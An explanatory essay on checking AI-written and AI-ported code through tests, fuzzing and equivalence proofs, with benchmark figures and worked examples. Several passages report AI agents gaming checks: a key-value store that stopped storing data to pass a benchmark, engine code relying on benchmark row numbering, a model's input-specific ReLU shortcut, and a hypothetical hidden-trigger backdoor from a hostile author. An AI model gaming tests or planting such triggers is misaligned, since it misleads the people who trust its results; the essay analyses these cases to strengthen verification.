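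Unlike Sumner, GitHub kept releasing new versions while it replaced the old code piece by piece, in 128 *pull requests* (sets of changes that colleagues can review). If something breaks after such a change, the cause is probably in the piece that just changed. But the pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each (800,000 in total), so it seems unlikely that people compared every line with the original.

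A third port had to deal with behaviour that no test covered. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes porting the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but users of a live service often rely on quirks that nobody has written down. Anthropic therefore checked the new version against the existing Python one, which in effect served as the specification, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. This is still differential testing, so it covers only the requests on which someone compares the two versions.

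### What Bun's tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Here is one in simplified form:

```
Zig                                  Rust

assert(insertStale(f) == i)          debug_assert!(insert_stale(f) == i)
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. In Rust, `debug_assert!` and everything inside it disappear from the released version. The released version therefore skipped the call to `insert_stale`, which adds a file to a list that Bun's development server needs. Debug builds worked, but the released version sometimes failed to update a web page after an edit. A proof about the debug build would have missed this too, because the released version is a different program.

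Another regression affected text in a format that uses two bytes per unit. If the data had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one, but the Rust code crashed. The two versions are equivalent under the precondition that the number of bytes is even. An honest attempt to prove them equivalent without that precondition would have failed and revealed the problem.

A third came from a placeholder. The model set the size of certain memory blocks to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that the real value would come later. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million. Tests with fewer names could not reveal the lower limit, but some real projects exceeded it.

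Some differences were improvements. The first Rust release fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a file with 25,000 nested tables, because the old parser ran out of stack memory. The Rust parser used less memory and read the file, so the test failed. Conditional equivalence, which exempts inputs where the old version was wrong, is closer to what users want here than full equivalence, which would require keeping the bugs.

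Nineteen regressions is a small number for half a million lines of code, and an experienced team might well have introduced more. But these are only the ones someone has noticed, and the test suite missed all of them even though it is much larger than most programs' test suites.

### How often refactorings change behaviour

Experiments on small programs give a better idea of how much tests miss, because researchers can compare the two versions on many more inputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (February 2026), Dristi and Dwyer tested six models on Python problems from three standard collections. They asked each model either to simplify a program or to make it faster, and to return it unchanged if it couldn't do so safely.

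They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any mismatch as a change in behaviour. Out of 4,368 refactorings, they set aside 830 that timed out or didn't compile. The rest gave these results:

| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
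| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |

Overall, 26% of the refactorings changed behaviour, from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying a program was about as risky as speeding it up. The collections' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. If every refactoring that matched the original program on the generated inputs also passed those tests, then about one in 14 of the refactorings that passed was faulty.

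These models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models that ported Bun. The share of faults that the tests missed probably carries over better to newer models, since it depends largely on the tests. It might even be higher for them, if the mistakes they still make are subtle. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed about the same share of faults. However, its programs are longer, so they have more behaviour to test.

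Fuzzing can miss differences too, so 26% may be an underestimate.

### Comparing only what callers read

*Regression verification* is an attempt to replace some of this testing with proofs. It saves work by handling one function at a time. Once a tool has proved that the old and new versions of a function agree, it can reuse this result in proofs about the functions that call it, without analyzing its body again.

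This reuse breaks down when a developer changes a function on purpose, because its two versions no longer agree. This happens with the box-shrinking bug that Charalambous and colleagues use as their example. The function that calls `shrink` stays the same:

```
usable_width(b):
    o := shrink(b)
    return o.w

Old shrink(b):
    o.w := b.w - 2
    o.h := b.h
    return o

New shrink(b):
    o.w := b.w - 2
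    o.h := b.h - 2
    return o
```

For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old version returns 8 by 6 and the new one returns 8 by 4. Comparing both dimensions would report the fix as an error. But `usable_width` reads only the width, so for that function only the widths need to agree.

The tool first asks a language model for a contract for the old `shrink`. In this case the contract says that the function may change o.w and o.h, and that afterwards o.w = b.w − 2. It says nothing about the value of o.h. Two checks follow, both by the verifier ESBMC:

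- *Enforcement* proves that the old function satisfies the contract. It writes only to o.w and o.h, and it does set o.w to b.w − 2.
- *Replacement* compares the versions with the contract standing in for the old one. The verifier gives the old o.w and o.h arbitrary values and assumes only that o.w = b.w − 2. It then runs the new code and checks that the two widths are equal, which they are.

Soundness follows because the contract permits any output the old function actually returns (by enforcement), and every permitted output has the same width as the new function's output (by replacement). The old and new functions' outputs therefore have the same width.

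The model therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it proposed the false claim that the old function sets o.h to b.h − 2, enforcement would fail. If it proposed something true but too weak, such as o.w ≤ b.w, enforcement would succeed, but replacement would fail because the contract permits a width of 10 for the box above. That would be a false alarm and not a false proof. (The tool also checks for contracts whose precondition can never hold, since any function satisfies those.)

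When enforcement fails because the function writes somewhere the contract doesn't allow, the tool sends the model the file, line and expression of that write. The model gets up to five attempts.

In a large program, `shrink` might call other functions, and those might call hundreds more. The tool needs real contracts only for functions above a chosen depth. For functions at that depth, it generates contracts that allow them to change anything they can reach, and it ignores everything below. A smaller depth reduces the work and makes false alarms more likely, but doesn't make the analysis unsound.

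### How well partial contracts work

Charalambous and colleagues first tested whether models can write such contracts. On 51 small C programs, Kimi K2.6 produced a contract that passed both checks for 40, and Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B did so for 36 each. Most successes came on the first attempt. Kimi and Opus each succeeded on five of six functions from a program that reads security certificates, and Qwen succeeded on three.

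They then asked each model to strengthen its contracts beyond what the caller needed. For Opus, 18 of the 20 contracts that the tool could compare did not become stronger, and the figures for the other models were 13 of 15 and 14 of 18. They conclude that strengthening can usually stop at a partial contract. This may not hold for contracts with more complicated conditions, many of which the comparison leaves out.

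The actual comparison of two program versions went less well. EqBench-C has 272 pairs of C programs. Without contracts, the tool decided only 70 of them and otherwise ran out of time or failed. They then added contracts for the undecided pairs:

| | Pairs decided | Matched the label | Reported a difference in a pair labelled equivalent | Reported equivalence in a pair labelled different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
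| No contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| With Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| With Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

With Opus, the contracts added 35 decisions, of which nine were correct and 26 were apparent false alarms. Across all models, every correct decision that contracts added was a real difference rather than a proof of equivalence. The one disputed proof, with Qwen, is for a pair that agrees whenever the old version finishes, so the pair satisfies the weaker relation that the tool aims to prove. On these pairs, contracts helped to find differences but hardly helped to prove that a change is safe, which is the main aim.

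The programs were also short, and none of the experiments checked edits made by a language model. The method requires both versions to be in C and take the same parameters, so it suits edits within a program and could not have checked the port of Bun.

Sarker and colleagues measure the share of inputs on which a patch changes the result. This is useful when a proof of equivalence fails or would be irrelevant. The share depends on which output we compare. For `shrink`, it is 100% for whole boxes and 0% for widths. A developer who expected a fix to affect a few rare inputs and got 100% would know to investigate.

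### Asking models for a relational proof

In this approach, the model supplies a fact about one version and the verifier completes the proof. A more ambitious plan is for the model to rewrite the program and also prove the rewrite correct. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier step in this direction, LLMLift (2024). Its model translates a program into a specialized language and supplies the loop invariants, and an SMT solver checks that the two versions agree. LLMLift's proofs follow a fixed template, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiments the model chooses how to divide up the programs and what to claim about each part.

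Each claim relates a piece of one program to a piece of the other, as in relational Hoare logic. The model can also divide the programs differently for different outputs. One of their small examples shows why this is useful:

```
Reference                     Candidate

x := x + 1                    y := y + 2
z := 2 * x                    w := y + 1
w := z + 1                    z := y
```

Suppose y in the candidate starts at twice the value of x in the reference. If x is 3 and y is 6, both programs finish with z = 8 and w = 9. But they compute z and w in opposite orders, so no single division of the two programs works for both outputs. To prove that z agrees, we can divide the reference after its second line and the candidate after its first. At those points, z in the reference equals y in the candidate, and the candidate's last line copies y into z. For w, we can divide the reference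 after its first line and the candidate after its second. Another rule combines the two results.

If the model can't prove a claim, it may leave that claim as an explicit assumption, which the solver cvc5 then tries to check directly. The checker accepts the proof if every step follows the rules, the claims fit together, and cvc5 confirms all the assumptions.

### A convincing argument with a false invariant

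The two versions of the Mandelbrot program show what this format adds to an explanation in words. They reset x and y at different times, so the values can differ between pixels.

Wang and colleagues asked models to explain in ordinary language whether the programs are equivalent. Opus 5.5 correctly answered that they are, but its argument includes the false claim that x and y have the same values in both programs each time execution reaches the head of the outer loop. The next step contradicts this claim by correctly describing when each program resets x and y. GPT-6.1 Sol also answered correctly. Its argument contains no such false claim, but it omits how the two programs' states are related between pixels, which the final induction requires.

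Both arguments are easy to believe because the main idea is right. In the proof format, the gap causes a check to fail. For example, if Opus's claim is used as the loop invariant, the proof fails because a pass of the loop might not preserve it.

Opus eventually found the correct invariant, which has three cases. Its first attempt proved only the set-up code and used a single assumption to cover the outer loops, which contain 80% of the two programs' statements. It proved the rest when the system prompted it to justify that assumption, and the finished proof had 87 steps. Sol proved everything in its first response.

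### How many proofs passed

The full experiment set each model 200 tasks, with 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small invented languages. One language has unfamiliar symbols, such as a square for addition. The other also reverses the conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. Each pair has between 25 and 86 statements in total.

In the version with feedback, the system sent back proofs it couldn't read, prompted the model to prove each remaining assumption, and reported failed steps. The model could then revise the whole proof up to twice.

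| Model | Right answer in words | First proof accepted | Accepted with feedback | Share of statements assumed in accepted first proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | Over 97% | 16% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | About half | 94% |

Feedback raised the overall acceptance rate from 56.4% to 79.7%. Some of the early failures had little to do with reasoning, such as the 58 of Opus's 200 first responses that were malformed. The models' correct answers in words are weak evidence because every pair of programs was equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

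The last column matters most for judging what the models proved. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs that their solver could show to be equivalent, so a model could pass by assuming the entire goal and leaving cvc5 to prove it. In 38 of Luna's 81 accepted first proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80, the model derived nothing about any statement. Sol used the loop rule, which requires an invariant, in 77% of its accepted first proofs, compared with about 17% for Luna and Qwen.

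Assumptions about loops also get a weaker check, because the solver examines only a limited number of passes and would miss a difference that first appears later. It also treats numbers as having a fixed number of bits, although integers in the two languages can be any size. A proof that the checker accepts may therefore not cover every input, especially if it relies on assumptions about loops.

Sol did better by this standard. On the simplest group of pairs, 60 of its 68 accepted first proofs had no assumptions, but on the most complicated group, only 16 of 53 had none.

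Some proofs failed even though every assumption in them was true. Suppose one claim is that x agrees after the first half of the programs, and another is that the outputs agree if both x and i agree at the halfway point. Both claims can be correct, but they don't prove that the outputs agree unless i is also shown to agree at the halfway point. The solver confirmed every assumption in 161 of Luna's first responses, but 23 of those responses contained a false link of this kind between claims.

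Models can't replace the solver either. Wang and colleagues gave each model individual claims from its own proofs and asked whether they were true. The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims, but most of the claims were true, and the models accepted 27 of 411 claims that cvc5 had refuted.

### A much harder test in Lean

Lin and Chen (2026) report almost the opposite result in *OEIS-Equiv*. They also gave models 200 pairs of equivalent programs, but no model proved more than three of the pairs equivalent.

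The two programs in each pair compute a sequence of whole numbers from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An automated search had found one, written in a tiny language with arithmetic, conditions and loops. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other from the encyclopedia's description. Lin and Chen kept pairs that agreed on every input from 0 to 200 and on six larger ones. They then wrote a proof in Lean for each of the 200 final pairs, so every task has a solution. The proofs range from 9 to 1,012 lines.

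A made-up example shows what such a proof involves. One program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the other returns n(n + 1)/2. Both return 0 for n = 0. If they agree for n, then for n + 1 the loop adds n + 1 to the old total, giving n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is what the formula returns. By induction, they agree for every n ≥ 0.

In Lean, the model must also keep track of which type of number each expression uses. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so (n − 1) + 1 gives 1 when n = 0, whereas with integers it gives 0. The programs in these tasks mix the two types, and a proof that confuses them fails.

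The models had one attempt each and could not run Lean:

| Method | Tasks proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1 |
| One-line scripts of Lean's automatic proof methods | 21 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote half of all the programs but proved none of the pairs equivalent. The three general-purpose models typically produced between 60,000 and 115,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and most responses ended before reaching the limit. Together, the models proved eight tasks, all of them among the 21 that a single line of automatic methods could prove.

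### Why the results differ

The two experiments both count "equivalence proofs", but the tasks have little in common:

| | Wang and colleagues | Lin and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | One is a rewrite of the other | Written independently |
| Unproved steps | Allowed if the solver confirms them | Not allowed |
| Loops | Solver may check a limited number of passes | Proof must cover every number of passes |
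| Proof language | A simple text format | Lean |
| Feedback | None, or up to two revisions | None |

Even the first proofs in Wang and colleagues' experiment passed 56.4% of the time, so feedback can't be the main reason for the gap. Differences between the models can't explain most of it either, because GLM-5.3 had 53% of its first proofs accepted in that experiment, while the closely related GLM-5.2 proved 1% of the Lean tasks. But GLM-5.3's accepted proofs assumed 77% of the statements, which Lean would not have allowed.

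How the two programs are related probably matters as well. When one is a rewrite of the other, most of their steps correspond, so a proof can match those steps using only simple relations between variables. A program found by automated search may compute the same sequence in a completely different way. The proof then requires working out what each program computes, which relational reasoning was meant to avoid.

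Lin and Chen's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that models can write correct code without being able to reason about it. Each model had one attempt at each task, but a single wrong name or missing conversion makes a Lean proof fail, and people who write such proofs rely constantly on Lean's error messages. The comparison with one-line scripts is also uneven, because the researchers tried a series of scripts on each task. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

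Models can do much more with access to a proof assistant. For example, AI agents wrote almost all of the verified GPU code in Kuiper for KernelBench's 100 single operations. So the OEIS-Equiv result is best read as a measure of what these six models can prove in one try without tools, and it is a poor guide to whether an agent could prove its own refactoring correct.

### When a proof lets faster code take over

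Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so developers can use equivalence proofs to make their programs faster. A developer can write a simple version of a function, prove important facts about it, and separately write a faster version. If Lean accepts a proof that the two always return the same result, the program can run the faster one, and every fact about the simple version's results still holds. In the example above, the formula could replace the loop, which saves n additions.

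The compression library lean-zip works this way, with a proof that lets faster code replace a simple version. Compression suits the approach because its most important requirement is easy to state: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. This is much easier to prove for short, simple code than for code with hand-tuned tables and buffers. Once it is proved for the simple version, the developer or model that writes the fast version only has to show that the two agree.

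The same arrangement helps with later edits. An AI system can rewrite the fast version repeatedly while the simple version stays fixed as the reference program. If an edit changes a result, no valid proof of equality exists, so Lean will reject any attempt. Lean may also reject the old proof after a harmless edit, because the proof followed the structure of the old code, and a person or a model then has to repair it.

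## What a proof about two programs establishes about AI-written code

Suppose an AI system rewrites a program, and a checker accepts a proof that the old and new versions agree. The people who will run the new version want to know something broader, which is whether it behaves acceptably. Getting from the proof to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The reference program behaves acceptably.
2. The relational property covers everything that matters.
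3. The formal model matches the code that runs.
4. The checker is sound, and the AI system can't influence what the checker requires.

If all four are true, the candidate program behaves acceptably too. But the proof can't establish any of them.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about software in general. It defines the *requirement gap* as the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and the *model gap* as the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. A sound proof ensures only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, so it closes neither gap.

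Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for small, fixed tasks. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one can state the right output for all 65,536 input pairs and model the circuit's logic exactly. Even then, a proof would not cover the circuit's power use or how it behaves when hot.

### Is the old program good enough?

Full equivalence preserves old bugs, so it would rule out the fixes in Bun's first Rust release and any other change in behaviour that users want. Conditional equivalence allows fixes, but someone then has to specify the inputs on which the old version was right, and relational verification was supposed to make that kind of specification unnecessary.

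For a port or a refactoring, though, it is often enough to know that the new version is no worse than the old one, because people already use the old version despite its bugs.

New features are harder because no old program has them, but a proof can still rule out the common accident in which a new feature breaks an old one. Suppose a developer adds an option that makes a program print its results as a table. The proof would take as a precondition that the option is off, and show that the old and new versions then print exactly the same text. The feature itself would still need tests or a separate specification.

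One can also write a slow, simple version of the feature first and use that as the reference, as in lean-zip. But if the same AI system writes both versions from the same instructions, it may misread them in the same way both times. The proof that the two programs agree will then be valid, even though both are wrong. lean-zip's separate proof that compression loses nothing gives it some protection against this.

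### The database that stopped storing data

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to speed up a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values in a predictable way from a starting number (a *seed*), so the new version kept only the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark read it.

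The written requirements did not include a rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to include one either. Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that fixing either the requirements or the unrealistic test data would not have fixed the other.

Requiring a proof of equivalence with the original store would have caught this. If a user saves "hello" under the name "greeting", the original returns "hello" and the new version returns whatever the pattern gives, so the two programs are not equivalent. Nobody has to remember to require that a database stores data, because the old program already stores it. This is probably the best argument for using an old program as the specification.

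The precondition still matters. If it allowed only values that follow the benchmark's pattern, the two stores would agree and the proof would succeed.

What a proof establishes also depends on which outputs it compares. Another candidate might keep every value in memory and never write to disk. It would give the same response as the original to every sequence of requests, so a relation between responses would hold, but a power cut would erase all the data. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes the locks that stop two requests from changing the same value at once. The new version is faster and gives the same results when requests arrive one at a time, so a proof that covers only such runs would still succeed.

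We can fix this by putting more into the relation. We can treat what a program writes to disk as part of its output, or allow a crash at any point and compare what survives. Each addition makes the proof harder and can rule out good optimizations. For example, a candidate that must write to disk in exactly the same order as the original can't save time by grouping several writes together.

### Speed and tolerances

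The relation proved between two programs usually doesn't cover speed. *GenDB-V*, a system from Cornell, has AI agents write database engines and then formally verifies them. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) reports that GenDB-V's code for individual queries was on average 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading databases. Much of the gain came from preparing data structures for each query in advance. Some of the code also relied on how the benchmark's data generator numbers rows, which let it replace a slow search for matching rows with simple arithmetic. The code returns correct results on every database, but this trick is fast only on data with that numbering.

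A relational cost bound can cover some of this, though only for abstract steps. Memory use also needs a separate check. In one benchmark described in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, but used more memory.

A tolerance also allows another kind of unwanted behaviour, because the candidate's output can differ in any way within it. Suppose a program calculates a score for each loan applicant, the bank approves scores of at least 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The candidate could subtract 0.0001 from the scores of one group, and the bank would then wrongly reject members of that group with true scores between 0.5 and 0.5001.

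A malicious candidate could also use the tolerance to leak information. Near 1.5, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so about 1,700 of them are within 0.0001 of the right result. By choosing among them, the candidate could hide 10 bits of a secret key in every number it returns.

If later code has sensitivity K, a difference of at most ε changes its result by at most K·ε, so one can choose ε small enough to keep that change harmless. But a yes-or-no decision has no finite sensitivity, so for the loan program it makes sense to require the same decision as well as a similar score. To prevent leaks, one can require the outputs to match bit for bit, or prove separately that the secret doesn't affect the output.

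### Does the model match the running code?

A proof is about a mathematical description of a program. The program's real behaviour also depends on translators, compilers, supporting libraries and hardware, any of which can have bugs. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a verified implementation of the compression format zlib on generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow (a write outside the allocated memory). The overflow was outside the scope of the proof, in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

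The problem is worse when a language model writes the description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called SysMoBench. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

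In a relational proof, this kind of mistake could hide the very difference the proof is meant to reveal, for instance if one of RESOLVE's agents left a special case out of a simplified kernel.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend mechanical translation, with fixed rules for each construct of the programming language. Such a translator can be wrong too, but fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. They also suggest differential testing of the formal model against the real program. Some of the systems for GPU kernels take one or the other of these precautions.

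Another option is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a real improvement, partly because many programming languages compile to the same machine code. But he points out that one must still trust the descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs programs.

If both programs call the same exponential function on the same number, as in some of Browne and colleagues' proofs, an error in that function can't invalidate the relational proof, though it could invalidate a proof that one program calculates a correct probability.

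The gap between proof and code also causes arguments about what "verified" should mean. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that the company tells its customers what it verifies, against which specification and under which assumptions. Cryspen also began revising its documentation to make this clearer. Both sides seem to accept that users need to know more than that the code is "verified".

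### Proofs that leave out the intended claim

Even with a sound checker and an accurate model, the proved statement may not be the one people wanted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this can happen. They repeated an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and software then converts it to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of small programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

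Dafny accepted nearly all the programs. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition mentioned a function or condition defined in the separate specification file:

| Collection | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
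| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | About 11% | 2.3% |

So around nine in ten of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about their answers. The prompt contained examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumes these hold during the proof and checks them only when the program runs.

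The programs may still have been correct, since 92.6% of all attempts on HumanEval passed the collection's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results, and suspect that the low figures come largely from the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition for the model to imitate. The last column is also a crude measure, because a useful postcondition such as "the result is twice x" fails the check if it mentions nothing from the specification file, and a named condition that is always true passes.

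They then tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition isn't tied to the specification. It produced Rust programs in which every component had a proof, but 124 of 1,080 such programs (11.5%) for one collection and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or the tests themselves rather than from bad specifications.

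Passing the tests did not show that the specification was good either. Of the 1,316 programs in the second collection that passed, only 535 also passed further checks. One of these checks is whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

In one example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 meets this specification.

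A relational property makes this mistake harder. If the reference is a simple loop that finds the largest number, it returns 7, so a candidate that returns 0 isn't equivalent to it. The whole claim, that the two programs return the same number for every list, fits on one line, which a person can check without knowing how the proof works.

The statement being proved can still be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step no longer applied to anything and became provable. An equivalence claim with an impossible precondition is provable for the same reason. An AI system that can edit the reference program can get a meaningless proof even more easily, by replacing the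 reference with a copy of the candidate.

As a defence, the system that writes the candidate should not make these choices. Someone else should fix the reference program, the precondition and the relation beforehand, and the checker should confirm that the finished proof refers to those exact versions and adds no assumptions. RESOLVE and Browne and colleagues' system both include safeguards of this kind. Another useful check is to change the reference program so that it returns wrong answers, then run the checker again. If the checker still accepts the proof, the proof doesn't depend on the reference program's answers.

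The remaining worry is the checker's soundness, since a capable system might find and use a bug in it. Keles says that people now discuss this possibility when a new Lean proof appears, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

### Faults that tests will not reach

With so much left to trust, one might ask why anyone should bother with a proof when testing is so much easier. The best reason applies when the author of the code may be careless or hostile. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating all agent-written software as possibly compromised, even if nobody suspects the agent of bad intentions. Consider this pair:

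```
Reference                     Candidate

return f(x)                   if x = 7316209958141036227:
                                  return 0
                              return f(x)
```

Suppose x is a 64-bit number and f(x) is never 0. There are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and only one of them triggers the fault. A million random tests will hit it with probability

1,000,000 / 2^64 ≈ 5 × 10^−14,

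or about 5 in 100 trillion. Running a billion tests per second for a year raises the probability to only about 0.17%.

An equivalence proof has to cover both branches, even the one that runs only when x is 7316209958141036227. For that branch it must show that f(x) = 0, which is false, so the proof fails, and a solver may well return that number as the counterexample.

A better tester would also catch this fault. Some fuzzers try the numbers that a program compares its input with, and anyone who reads the code can see the strange number. But a hostile author could write the condition as `hash(x) = h`, where `hash` is a cryptographic function that nobody knows how to reverse. Then neither the fuzzer nor the reader can work out which input triggers the fault.

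The proof requirement still works. If any input triggers the fault, the claim of equivalence is false, and a sound checker will not accept it. The solver probably can't find that input either, but then the proof fails. The code is accepted only if its author can show that it has no such fault, whereas testing would accept it unless someone found one. The requirement may occasionally block harmless code, but a genuine optimization rarely needs a branch like this.

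AI systems have already written code with triggers, apparently to score well rather than to do harm. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a ReLU shortcut for one input shape. A proof covering all inputs of that shape would have exposed the shortcut.

None of this helps with faults outside the relation. A hostile author who can't change the results could still make the program extremely slow on one input, or have it send data over the network if the relation doesn't treat messages as outputs.

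### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Proving that a single program has a desirable property requires no reference program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind, a collaboration with the startup Theorem.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which pass strings of bytes to a library and check whether it crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 such tests in 123 libraries. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

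The proofs are about RISC-V machine code. They total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. The proofs don't cover problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware.

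Those bugs are a warning for relational verification, because well-tested libraries like these are natural reference programs.

But a library can return nonsense without crashing. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty result could easily be proved never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

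The table compares the two kinds of proof, on the assumption that the equivalence proof also requires both versions to crash on the same inputs:

| Fault in the new version | Equivalence with the old version | No-crash proof |
|---|---|---|
| New crash | Detects | Detects |
| New wrong answer | Detects | Misses |
| Crash that the old version also has | Misses | Detects |
| Wrong answer that the old version also gives | Misses | Misses |

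If one proof shows that the old version never crashes and another shows that the new version is equivalent to it in this sense, the new version never crashes either, so nobody has to repeat the first proof after every rewrite.

Part of Anthropic's project was close to relational verification. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. They differed on roughly 850, all of them known edge cases. These differences show why it is still worth running both programs when the proof uses only a description of one of them.

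### Has the difficulty moved to specifications?

Optimists about AI and verification mostly argue that AI will lower the cost of proofs. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, a verified operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, which took years of expert work. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs cheap enough for formal verification to go mainstream. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He wrote that it doesn't matter if the system makes things up, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the system can try again.

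Much of this has since happened. Keles, who was already writing about the subject then, thinks it is now hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. *libshrincs* (2026), a good example on a smaller scale, is a C implementation of part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with a machine-checked proof connecting the code to the scheme's security. Language models wrote most of the proof under human guidance. Human reviewers can concentrate on the definitions, assumptions and final theorem, and there is a tutorial for those who don't know Rocq.

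Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Lorica that proofs act as guardrails, letting AI systems try optimizations that engineers would hesitate to make. Agents have repeatedly rewritten parts of lean-zip in this way.

The sceptics accept that proofs have become easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove and how to model the program, and that language models are not yet reliable at either. They cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 89.5% of its translations compiled, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. In another study, language models that reviewed specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, as Anthropic does in the opposite one. The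 figures from Vempaty and colleagues support the sceptics, but come from one model and fairly simple tasks.

Keles complains instead that a claim about all inputs depends on definitions, models and tools that few people can assess, whereas anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the reported input and seeing it fail. When verified programs were rare, experts studied each one for years and still found bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than experts can examine. He would drop that phrase and have people say which properties of which program they have verified.

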